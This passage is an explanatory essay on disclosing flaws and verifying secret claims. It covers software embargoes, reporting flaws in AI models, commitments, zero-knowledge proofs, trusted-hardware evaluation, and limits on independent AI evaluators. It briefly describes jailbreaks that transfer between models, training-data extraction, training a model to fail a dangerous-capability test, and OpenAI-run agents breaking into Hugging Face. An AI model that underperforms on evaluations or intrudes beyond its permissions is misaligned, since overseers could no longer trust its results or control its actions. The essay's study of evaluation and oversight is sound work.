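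Some of the patches caused new problems. One for Windows 7 let any user take complete control of the computer, and another stopped some machines with AMD chips from starting. Art Manion of CERT/CC described these failures to the Senate in *Written Testimony of Art Manion* (2018). He blamed the complexity of the repair and, in some cases, the short notice, so telling more companies earlier might have prevented a few of the failures.

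Manion still judged the process "reasonably successful", though he thought it focused too much on preventing leaks. CERT/CC would have told more people. Over 30 years and tens of thousands of cases, it could recall only a few leaks by organizations it had notified. But hints about these flaws had begun to appear in public in November 2017, and Manion doubted that a secret this big could have survived a long embargo. Telling more people would therefore have required an earlier disclosure date, which the engineers might not have met. Fully removing most of the flaws required new processor designs, so users were only partly protected when the embargo ended.

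### Announcing that a flaw exists

Delays between one company's patch and another's are also common outside emergencies. For example, a chipmaker may repair its software in March, but a phone maker may not include the repair in an update until August. Until then, the phone's owner is exposed to a flaw that the chipmaker considers fixed.

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial to shorten this delay. The team now publishes a notice within about a week of reporting a flaw (Willis, 2025). The notice names the vendor, the product, and the dates of the report and the deadline. It reveals that the finding exists but withholds the method and the artifact, so a phone maker knows to ask its chip supplier about a coming patch.

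In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) liked the extra pressure on vendors but objected that a notice without any indication of severity could cause needless panic. He also objected that Google isn't neutral, because it gains when people lose confidence in a competitor's product.

Willis expected the notices to draw some unwelcome attention to vendors but give attackers no real help. He is probably right in most cases, because attackers already assume that phone software has flaws. A notice about a small, obscure program would narrow their search more.

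The notices have embarrassed Google as well as its competitors. On November 3, 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed six flaws that were still unfixed after their deadlines. Five were in Google's own Pixel phones or Android, and two of those had been open for 231 days. Google's presence on the list partly answers the second objection, although 33 of the 44 reports still within their deadlines concerned Apple.

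It is harder to tell whether the trial has shortened the wait for users. Of the 57 listed flaws that vendors had dealt with in 2026, 54 took 90 days or less. But Project Zero wanted to reduce the delay in getting repairs onto users' devices, and for 46 of the 57 it didn't know when the repair had first reached anyone's device.

### Reporting flaws in AI models

Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a similar system for AI in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). Someone who finds a flaw would fill in a standard form that identifies the model and version, describes how to reproduce the flaw and says whom it might harm. AI companies would run reporting programs that accept more than security bugs, and would promise not to sue or ban researchers who follow the rules. A coordinating center would pass each report to every developer it might concern. The proposal borrows heavily from software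 security, and there was little evidence of how well it would work for AI.

Some researchers have already applied a software-style disclosure deadline to an AI model. In 2023 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found a way to make ChatGPT reproduce passages of its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on August 30 and published on November 28, 90 days later. They pointed out that a company could easily block their request, but the model would still contain the text it had memorized.

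A later case went more smoothly because the companies could change the service around the model. In 2024 Carlini and others published a way to recover part of the hidden design of commercial models, having waited until OpenAI and Google had altered their services to hinder it. At OpenAI's request, the researchers also left out one of the numbers they had recovered, but others could still check the published method on other models.

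### When AI finds the flaws

AI companies now also use their models to find flaws in other people's software. Google applies Project Zero's 90-day deadline and early notices to flaws found by Big Sleep, an AI system that looks for vulnerabilities. Anthropic's rules, published in March 2026, also set a normal limit of 90 days, and the company generally waits about 45 days after a patch before releasing technical details. OpenAI's June 2025 policy left the timing open by default, partly because the company expected AI to find more flaws and more complicated ones.

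A deadline can hurry a vendor that is stalling, but it can't do much to speed up one that is overwhelmed. If an AI system found 1,000 flaws in a free program whose two volunteers can together repair five a week, they would fix about 64 in 90 days. A finder that kept to a 90-day deadline would then publish the other 936 to everyone, including attackers.

Anthropic faced a version of this problem in April 2026, when it reported that vendors had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws one of its models had found. It had human experts check the most serious reports before sending them, to avoid flooding volunteers with mistaken reports. For some of the unpatched flaws, it published only a *hash*, a short code that can later prove it had the finding by that date. A finder could also send a patch with each report, or spread the reports out so that each deadline starts when a volunteer has time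 to work on the flaw. Spreading them out leaves the later flaws unrepaired for longer, so it makes sense to send the most dangerous ones first.

### When there is nothing to patch

Programmers can usually remove a software flaw by changing some code, but nobody can point to the few weights that make a model answer a dangerous request. The developer can train the model to refuse, or add a filter that catches the answer, but a differently worded request may still get through. If testers need ten hours to beat the new safeguard, up from ten minutes for the old one, the flaw is smaller but still there.

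Flaws are even harder to fix in a model whose weights have been released. The developer can publish a corrected model, but anyone who wants the flawed one will keep their copy. A disclosure deadline might make the developer more careful with its next model, but it wouldn't protect people from the current one.

The same flaw can also affect many companies. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues found that text designed to defeat the safeguards of openly released models often worked on commercial chatbots too. Someone who finds such a flaw faces the choice Google faced with Spectre. She may have to warn direct competitors and small firms that have built products on a free model, and each additional recipient makes a leak more likely.

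A dangerous capability may have no vendor to fix it. A model that is good at redesigning toxins isn't malfunctioning, and its developer may be unable to remove the skill without making the model worse at designing medicines. The useful fix may have to come from someone else, as it did when DNA companies updated their screening software. Those companies may be slow to act on a warning about a product they neither made nor sold.

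The table suggests what could end an embargo in each case.

| Finding | Who can reduce the danger | What could end the embargo |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software flaw | The vendor | A patch, or the deadline |
| Way around the safeguards of a hosted model | The developer, in part | A new safeguard that outsiders have tested, or a fixed date |
| The same weakness in several companies' models | Each developer separately | One shared date, with early notice to all of them |
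| Flaw in released weights | Services that host the model, and makers of later models | A date for the warning; the method waits until it adds little to what attackers have |
| Dangerous capability | Outside defenders, such as DNA companies | A working defense in wide use, or the method becoming public elsewhere |

Withholding details until a flaw is fixed isn't safe by itself. As with the type H toxin, outsiders may be unable to tell whether the condition for publishing has been met, for example if only the developer can test the new safeguard. The developer would also have a reason to keep saying the repair needs a little more time.

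A fixed date avoids this, but publishing everything on that date could be reckless if no defense exists. Instead, the finder might be free after 90 days to announce that the flaw exists, how serious it is and whether the developer has reduced it. The method could be withheld for longer, provided somebody other than the developer reviews the reasons for secrecy every few months.

The parties would have to agree at the start on who conducts that review and what counts as a repair. For a hosted model, a vetted outsider could retry the original attack and try some variations. If she still succeeds within an afternoon, she could say so publicly without revealing the attack's wording.

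## Can outsiders check a claim without seeing the evidence?

If a vetted outsider retests a model's safeguard and reports that it works, everyone else has to trust both her and the developer who let her in. Cryptographers and physicists have found ways to replace part of that trust with checks that a stranger can make. The critics of DES had no such check when they asked IBM whether its tables were sound. The simplest technique shows only that a file existed by a certain date, while the most ambitious lets an evaluator run a secret test on a model she never sees.

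### Commitments

A *cryptographic commitment* fixes the contents of a document before its author reveals it. She runs the document through a hash function, publishes the resulting short code, and keeps the document private. When she releases it, anyone can hash it and compare the codes. With SHA-256, a common hash function, changing "hello" to "Hello" changes the start of the code from 2cf24dba to 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two documents with the same SHA-256 code, so she can't swap in a different document.

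A hash hides a document only if nobody can guess the document's contents. If a developer commits to a test score by publishing the hash of a whole-number percentage, anyone could hash all 101 possible scores and see which one matches. The developer can prevent this by hashing the score together with a long random number and revealing both later.

The hashes that Anthropic published in April 2026 for unpatched software flaws were commitments of this kind. Anthropic listed 15, including two for attacks on web browsers and one for a way past a phone's lock screen. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) promised to release the document behind each hash within 135 days of reporting the flaw. But the list doesn't give the reporting dates, so readers can't tell from it when a document is overdue.

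In May the company started a public ledger of such hashes. It had reported 1,596 flaws by then, according to Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) listed 7,349 hashes and had reported 5,087 flaws to the software's maintainers, and it knew of 629 that had been patched. At first, each entry shows only a hash and a date. Anthropic adds the severity once it has reported the flaw, and names the software when the period of secrecy ends. Readers can then download the record and check it against the hash, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026).

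A hash does not show what is in the file. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that, for all a reader could tell, their files "could be empty". Counting the entries in a ledger can also be misleading, even when the ledger is kept honestly. Some of Anthropic's published totals fell in November because many of the flaws it had reported turned out to duplicate its other findings.

The ledger's "date committed" comes from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed or listed the hash. An outsider can safely rely only on the date when someone independent first saved a copy.

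A commitment also doesn't force anyone to reveal the document. About three weeks after the ledger launched, Garrity, whose employer sells information about software flaws, counted ten findings that were still secret after the 90-day limit (*Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*). These may not have been broken promises, because Anthropic's rules allow extensions. But the ledger keeps every hash, including those of withdrawn findings, so outsiders can count the documents that never appear.

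A developer could run five evaluations and publish only the reassuring one. If it had published hashes of all five test plans beforehand, outsiders would know that four results were missing.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets an honest prover convince a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything beyond the fact that it is true. A dishonest prover has almost no chance of convincing the checker of a false statement.

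Suppose Maya has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to Tom, who is color-blind. She wants to prove that their colors differ without telling him which is which. Tom holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, and decides whether to swap them. He then shows them again, and Maya tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same color, she would have to guess, and would be right half the time. Her chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row would be about one in a million, so after 20 correct answers Tom is convinced, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

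Tom's choices have to be unpredictable. In a published proof, a hash function usually generates the choices, so people can check the proof without talking to the prover.

In March 2026, Google's quantum computing group used such a proof to support an estimate of how large a quantum computer would have to be to break elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects cryptocurrencies and much internet traffic. Nobody has built a computer that can do this, but the people who must replace the cryptography need to know the size required. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an attack would take 1,200 *logical qubits* (error-corrected units of quantum memory) and 90 million *Toffoli gates*, the operations that largely determine the running time. A second version of the attack would use more qubits but fewer gates.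 The group withheld the *circuits*, the step-by-step designs for the computation, because attackers might use them.

They proved something narrower than the estimate, namely that they have a secret circuit with at most 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates that correctly adds points on Bitcoin's elliptic curve for 9,024 test inputs. To prove this, they wrote a public program that takes the secret circuit, publishes its hash, and generates the test inputs from the circuit's contents. The program simulates the circuit on every input, stops if an answer is wrong, and checks the number of qubits and gates. Separate software then produced a zero-knowledge proof that this program had run successfully.

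Generating the tests from the circuit stops the prover from choosing easy ones. The prover could still make trivial changes to a bad circuit, each producing new tests, until one version passed. A circuit that is wrong on 1% of inputs would pass 500 tests about once in 150 attempts (0.99⁵⁰⁰), so a cheating prover would soon succeed. With 9,024 tests the chance is about one in 2¹³⁰, too small for retrying to work. The proof doesn't have to rule out circuits that are wrong on fewer than 1% of inputs, because the attack still works with them.

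Readers have to derive the full estimate from this statement by ordinary reasoning. The attack needs 28 such additions, each with table lookups that add about 197,000 gates. This brings each addition to about 2.9 million gates and the whole attack to about 81 million, which is within the published limit. The proof also doesn't establish the paper's most alarming claim, that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could find a key in about nine minutes, because that claim depends on assumptions about future hardware.

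### A forged proof and a short-lived secret

Within weeks, the security company Trail of Bits had produced a false proof that Google's software accepted. The proof was for a circuit that supposedly did the same job with no Toffoli gates. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains that errors in the public program caused it to undercount the resources used by a specially prepared circuit. The cryptography correctly proved that the program had run, but the program was faulty.

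Babbush and colleagues fixed the checking program in the second version of their paper, and their own circuits were unaffected. But anyone who relied on the first proof was trusting a few lines of code as much as the mathematics. Trail of Bits found the errors only because Google had published the program with instructions for using it. If Google had kept the program secret too, outsiders would have had no good reason to believe the proof.

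The circuits stayed secret for about two months. André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, then published his own circuits. Ivezic (2026), in *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, compares the versions designed to save qubits. Schrottenloher's uses 1,192 qubits and about 2.4 million Toffoli gates, which is slightly more qubits but fewer gates than Google's.

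Craig Gidney, who designed Google's circuits, congratulated him and concluded that "We should just publish openly." In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) objects that announcing a secret solution draws people to the problem, that knowing a solution exists can make it easier to find, and that violent people can learn from the proof whom to threaten. He also admits that the team had published a key technique four months earlier in a paper on another subject.

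The first two objections apply to any announcement that leaves out the method, so they aren't reasons to prefer an announcement without a proof. The case also can't show how much the news helped, because Schrottenloher had already co-written a design that used very few qubits. The proof gave outsiders a reason to believe the estimate during those two months, though Gidney considers the benefit negligible. The benefit might be larger for a result that rivals would need years to reproduce.

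### Warheads behind an information barrier

Arms-control inspectors have a similar problem with physical objects, which no computer program can read. If a treaty requires a country to dismantle 100 warheads, inspectors need to know that the warheads are real, but the country won't let them see how its warheads are built. An *information barrier* is a device that measures an object, compares it with a *template* taken from a genuine warhead, and shows only whether they match. The host country may worry that the device secretly records the measurements, and the inspectors may worry that it reports a match for any object.

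*A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposes a way to avoid recording the secret. The host fires neutrons through the object at an array of detectors. The detectors contain droplets that turn into bubbles when neutrons hit them, so they need no electronics that either side could rig.

Suppose a genuine warhead lets 300 neutrons through to one detector. Before the inspection, the host secretly loads that detector with a count of 700, and loads every other detector with whatever count would bring its total to 1,000 for a genuine warhead. If the object is genuine, the inspectors see the same total everywhere, apart from random variation of about 32, and learn nothing about the design. A dummy that lets 450 neutrons through to that first detector would produce a total of 1,150, which is too far from 1,000 to be chance.

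The host might try to cheat by loading the detector for the dummy with only 550. To catch this, the inspectors toss a coin to decide which loaded detectors to use on the template and which on the object. Half the time, they would use the 550 detector on the template and get 850. A host who cheats this way has about a one in 1,000 chance of going undetected for ten rounds.

In *A Physical Zero-Knowledge Object-Comparison System for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tested the idea at Princeton using arrangements of steel and aluminum cubes instead of warheads. The detectors could distinguish matching arrangements from different ones. This shows that the comparison works physically, but real warheads are more complicated and contain material that emits its own radiation.

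The method also protects the host only if the object matches. If it doesn't, the detectors show where it differs, so a genuine warhead placed slightly out of position could reveal part of its design.

A match is useful only if the template came from a real warhead. Inspectors could choose the template warhead at random from a deployed missile, since a country is unlikely to arm its missiles with dummies. The measurement can't confirm that the chosen warhead is real, and if it were a dummy, every matching dummy would pass.

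### Running a secret test on a secret model

Both sides have secrets in an AI evaluation, because the developer wants to protect its weights and the evaluator wants to protect her questions. If the developer of the model in the virology test saw the 150 questions, it could train the model to fail them. The score might fall from 72% to 10%, but the model would still help an attacker who asked something slightly different. Even an honest developer might accidentally include the questions in its training data, which would make later scores too high.

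In *Ensuring Mutual Privacy Is Necessary for Effective External Evaluation of Proprietary AI Systems*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) call this the problem of mutual privacy and argue that existing arrangements do too little to protect the evaluator in particular. For example, an evaluator who sends her questions through a developer's ordinary online service has to trust the developer not to keep them.

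Zero-knowledge proofs could address part of this problem, but they are slow. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) report in *zkLLM* that proving one run of a model with 13 billion weights took just under 15 minutes. At that speed, proving the 1,500 answers in the virology test would take about 16 days.

*Trusted hardware* is much faster. It uses a processor with a protected area, often called a "secure enclave", that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The developer and the evaluator first agree on a program to run the test. The chip loads the program, hashes it and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. Both sides can use this signed statement, called an *attestation*, to confirm that the agreed program is running. The developer then sends the weights and the evaluator sends her questions, both encrypted so that only the program can read them. The program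 runs the test and releases the score.

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute in a pilot it described in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (2024). Because the pilot used a small public model as a stand-in, it showed that the two sides could complete the procedure, but not that a developer would trust the procedure with its most valuable model.

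Later measurements suggest speed isn't the main obstacle. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested models with 8 billion to 70 billion weights. Confidential computing slowed most typical requests by less than 7% and barely slowed the largest model. The biggest commercial models run across many chips, and protecting the connections between those chips may slow them more.

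The developer also has to make sure that the test's output doesn't leak the weights. A score from 0 to 150 carries only about seven bits of information, while a billion weights at 16 bits each contain 16 billion, so the risk is small if the program releases only a score. But the evaluator may also want the model's answers, because she can't find mistakes in the marking without them. Someone would then need to review the output, as Census Bureau staff do, and that person would see some of the secrets.

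Attackers can compromise the hardware itself. In *TEE.fail* (2025), researchers attached equipment costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory and extracted keys that let them forge attestations for Intel and AMD processors. The attack requires physical access to the machine, so the weakness is serious if the developer runs the test in its own data center, but less so if a third party that both sides trust keeps the machine.

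### The right model and the right question

With each technique, outsiders can confirm something about a particular input, but someone else chose that input.

| Technique | What outsiders can confirm | What they still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The document hasn't changed since the hash appeared | That its contents are true and nothing important is missing |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A secret input passed a public check | That the check has no errors and tests something that matters |
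| Warhead comparison | The object matches the template | That the template came from a real warhead |
| Trusted hardware | The agreed program ran on the weights and questions supplied | That the chip is secure, the questions are good and the weights are those of the model in use |

A developer could give the evaluator an older, weaker model and sell a stronger one. To prevent this, the trusted hardware can attest to a hash of the weights it tested. Customers could compare that hash with the hash of the model they use, provided that model also runs on trusted hardware. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype of this kind, built using Llama 3.1, an openly released model.

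Changing a single weight produces an unrelated hash. If a developer updates its model every week, the hash from last week's evaluation no longer matches, even if the model's behavior has hardly changed. The safeguards around the model can also change while the weights stay the same. A developer might test the model with a strict filter and then relax it for paying customers, so the attestation would have to cover the filter as well.

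A valid attestation doesn't show that the test is good, because the score will still be wrong if the virology marking guide contains mistakes. The evaluator could let a second specialist check a random sample of the questions before the test, and publish a hash of the complete set so that any later change could be detected. The public would then have to trust the specialist's judgment of the questions, but wouldn't have to rely on the developer's account of the score.

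## Who decides what outside reviewers may say?

Outside evaluators may be allowed to run a secret test on a secret model but not to publish the score. They usually sign a nondisclosure agreement before they get access, and it often lets the developer read their report before anyone else does. Their independence depends on what the developer is allowed to do after reading it.

Suppose an outside reviewer writes that a developer's filter stopped only 60 of 100 dangerous requests because it checks only the first 2,000 words of each one. In a *review for confidentiality*, the developer can ask her to remove the word limit from her report because knowing it would help attackers. In a *review of conclusions*, the developer can also ask her to replace "only 60" with "most", or refuse to let her publish. A confidentiality review leaves readers with less evidence for her judgment, but after a review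 of conclusions they can't tell whether the judgment is hers.

Census Bureau staff who check an economist's tables have little reason to care whether her findings are flattering, but an AI developer is checking a report about itself. Reviewing for confidentiality also becomes hard to separate from reviewing the findings if the developer can call the figure of 60 confidential, because removing it would count as a confidentiality edit but would also remove the finding.

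### Meta's election studies

In 2020 Facebook, now Meta, invited outside academics to help study how its platforms affected that year's US presidential election. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academics. Meta's employees handled the users' raw data, but the academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, and took no pay from Meta. The company could check drafts for privacy and legal problems but couldn't veto a finding. The teams also registered their plans in advance, which made it harder to drop an unwelcome result quietly.

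These terms allowed a review for confidentiality but not a review of conclusions. The project's independent observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, published his assessment, "Independence by permission", in *Science* in 2023. He judged the studies rigorous but didn't recommend the arrangement as a model. The academics were independent only because Meta had agreed to it, and Meta influenced which studies came first. Its staff also knew what data existed, while the academics often didn't know what to ask for.

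A later dispute shows why this mattered. In one of the first papers, Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) compared Facebook's normal feed with one that showed the newest posts first. People who got the newest-first feed for three months saw more material from untrustworthy sources, and their political attitudes barely changed. In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues objected that Facebook had temporarily altered its algorithm around the election to slow false claims of voter fraud. The paper did not mention these changes, which reduced misinformation in the normal feed.

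To use invented numbers, suppose misinformation normally makes up 4% of what people see in the ordinary feed and 3.5% of what they see in the newest-first feed, and the emergency changes cut the ordinary feed's share to 3%. The ordinary algorithm would look better than the newest-first feed during the emergency, although it would be worse in a normal month.

Facebook had announced some emergency measures at the time, and Guess and colleagues had cautioned that a different algorithm might produce different results, so the omission doesn't show that Meta deceived anyone. But the academics' control over the text didn't prevent the omission. An outside reviewer can only write about what she knows, and the company will usually know more about its own systems.

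### A legal right to data in Europe

Under Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, a national regulator decides which researchers get a platform's data. An applicant must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding and be able to keep the data secure. Her project must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections or public health. If she qualifies, the regulator requires the platform to give her access.

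The platform has 15 days to ask the regulator to change the request, and may do so only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would seriously endanger its security or its confidential information, particularly trade secrets. It must then suggest another way to meet the request, and the regulator decides. The researcher has to commit to publishing her results free of charge, and Article 40 doesn't give the platform the right to approve the paper.

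This would have removed the need for Meta's permission but solved only part of the academics' difficulty. Researchers still have to know what data to request, and a platform can still object on trade-secret grounds before they see any of it. The detailed rules for non-public data took effect only in October 2025, so there is little evidence of how well they work. Article 40 also covers public data, and in December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to it. The article applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and it gives nobody a general right to inspect an AI developer's unreleased models.

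Governments can also leave a finding unpublished without classifying it. WIRED reported in August 2025 that the US standards institute NIST had never released a study of an October 2024 exercise in which outside researchers tried to make AI systems misbehave. People involved told the magazine that officials had feared a clash with the incoming Trump administration.

### OpenAI's written approval

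No law comparable to Article 40 governs most outside reviews of AI models, so the contract between the developer and the reviewer sets the terms. OpenAI's early terms were much weaker than Meta's. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it reported outside testers' findings "where possible and relevant" in its own system cards, the safety documents that companies publish with their models. OpenAI therefore chose which findings the public read there.

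That November, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) printed excerpts from its contracts with testers. Testers could publish their work for noncommercial research, but only after OpenAI approved it in writing. OpenAI described this as a check for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

The contracts defined confidential information so broadly that such a check could apply to any conclusion a tester drew. The definition covered the output of unreleased models and anything the tester created or discovered by using them. If the imaginary evaluator had tested an unreleased model, her figure of 60 would have been confidential until OpenAI released the model. One excerpt ended the duty of secrecy after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then a newer model would probably have replaced the one she tested.

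Factual accuracy is also an awkward ground for review. A developer can use it to correct real mistakes, such as a wrong version number, but could also use it to object that 100 requests were too few to support the finding. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the contract excerpts, because the contracts made their own terms confidential.

In June 2026 the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) published an evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol under an arrangement like this. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. METR said in a footnote that both sides informally understood the review to cover confidentiality, and that METR had not changed its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation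 as formal oversight that the public could rely on.

The footnote is useful because it distinguishes what OpenAI did from what it could have done. A reader who trusts METR can accept that nobody softened this report. But the next evaluator might have no such informal understanding, or might have one that a new manager doesn't honor.

### Reports that companies could not veto

METR had already obtained better terms for a broader study. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their best internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored AI in February and March 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR wrote a private report for each company, which then approved the non-public information METR could disclose. METR wrote the public report from this material. The companies received a draft a week before publication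 but had no right to approve it.

The companies could also redact or anonymize non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some supporting details were removed from the report without any note.

A company could also leave silently at any time before it approved the use of its information. Suppose six companies join such a study and the two with the worst results withdraw. The evaluators publish an accurate report on the remaining four, and readers conclude that the industry is safer than it is. Nothing suggests that this happened in METR's study, but readers cannot rule it out. The problem is similar when a developer publishes only the one reassuring evaluation out of five, except that here the evaluator has agreed in advance to allow the omission.

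METR was unusually frank about the informal pressures it faced. Its need for good relations with the companies affected which redactions it challenged. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Each of these choices is reasonable by itself, but an evaluator that no longer needed the companies might have made some of them differently.

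METR depends on companies for access but can still disagree with them in public. In May 2026 it reviewed part of an Anthropic report on the risk that Anthropic's models could automate research. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate, and pointed out that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR published its original review alongside a second version that accounted for Anthropic's planned corrections, so readers could see what had changed. METR's *Updates* (2026) lists further reviews of Anthropic's risk reports on October 20 and November 5, so the criticism evidently did not end the relationship.

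Outside review faced a harder test after AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July 2026. OpenAI let METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, examine its internal records. Reuters reported that OpenAI redacted non-public information from their August report. METR and Redwood also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI commented on it, though they said nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They acknowledged that concern about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced their drafting and redactions.

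So METR kept its tone in June, when OpenAI had the legal power to block its conclusions, but adjusted it in August. The edits may have improved the report, since a company's engineers can spot a misleading emphasis as well as an embarrassing one, but readers can't compare the two drafts to check. Even when a contract forbids a developer to veto conclusions, an evaluator can still soften them in order to be invited back.

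A third arrangement that summer was stricter. From July 21 to August 11, one researcher each from METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's systems for monitoring its own agents. OpenAI received a full 61-page report, but the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary and let OpenAI redact it. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they also could not independently disclose the redactions, though they expected more openness in future. There are good reasons to keep a detailed account of security weaknesses private, but much less reason to stop the evaluators from saying that a passage is missing.

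### The negotiations of autumn 2026

In September, after the Hugging Face report, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Both companies were now committed to *embedded evaluation*, in which outsiders work inside the company and use some of its internal systems.

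The contracts proved harder to agree on. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on October 5 both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One of Reuters's sources said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by October 8.

Anthropic replied that the description didn't fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, their conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to comment on and approve new firms' reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it normally redacts confidential information and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

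Anthropic's distinction is understandable because a new firm has no record of keeping secrets. But an approval right is hard to reconcile with Amodei's pledge unless it covers only confidentiality. The right would also give Anthropic the most control over the firms that have the least reputation to lose by publishing a harsh report and the most to gain from a second contract.

The companies' fear of leaks led to two other proposals. One was to have employees watch the evaluators as they worked. The other was to bar an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That restriction would protect secrets, but it would leave the evaluator with no other company to work at if the host was displeased.

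Evaluators set out their own minimum conditions in a public letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that President Trump and leading AI executives signed in late September, also called for independent evaluation but did not specify how reviewers should carry it out.

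In October Anthropic announced an agreement to give METR's staff "employee-like access" to its offices, hardware and internal systems. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, Anthropic told employees to share information with METR, except for some categories it considered too likely to leak, such as model architectures, the internal designs of its models. Excluding architectures may sometimes matter for safety, because a model's design can affect how much of its reasoning people can read. But with a written list, evaluators at least know in advance what they won't see, and employees know what they may discuss.

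### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI employees seem to have had no such clear line. That autumn the company dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI and the researchers disagree about why they were dismissed.

OpenAI said in a post on X that it had dismissed the three for a "breach of trust" after they had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns (Associated Press, 2026). It told NPR that they had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). The company had been investigating a leak about its model designs.

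The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and say they never received a written explanation. Korbak says he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organizations. He had shared a policy proposal with an outside researcher, but says OpenAI had authorized the conversation and he had removed company secrets first. According to The Wall Street Journal, both men say OpenAI's leaders cited their use of disappearing messages on the app Signal. OpenAI said it hadn't approved Signal for this purpose, but that the use of Signal was not the only reason.

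Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself.

Outsiders can't settle this dispute because OpenAI has not published the evidence behind its decision. A company has to be able to dismiss someone who leaks secrets. But Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside reviewers, and that could happen even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct. Employees who don't know which conversation broke the rules will probably avoid all of them. Evaluators then lose the people most likely to tell them about something like Facebook's emergency changes.

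### What four assessors accepted in November

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. All four study the behavior or inner workings of AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers but also plans to publish what it learns.

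Transluce, a nonprofit, has explained its terms in the most detail. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behavior. Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI sees the report first and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can reveal whether these restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It will also report what access it requested and what OpenAI refused.

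Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a large exception because the public can at least partly test a released model, but depends entirely on insiders and invited evaluators for information about an unreleased one. OpenAI's board-level Safety and Security Committee will get the complete version, so somebody with authority over the company will read the withheld findings.

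A six-person team from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) presents its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly as essential to the agreement. According to details quoted in the newsletter thezvi, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may then explain how the redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

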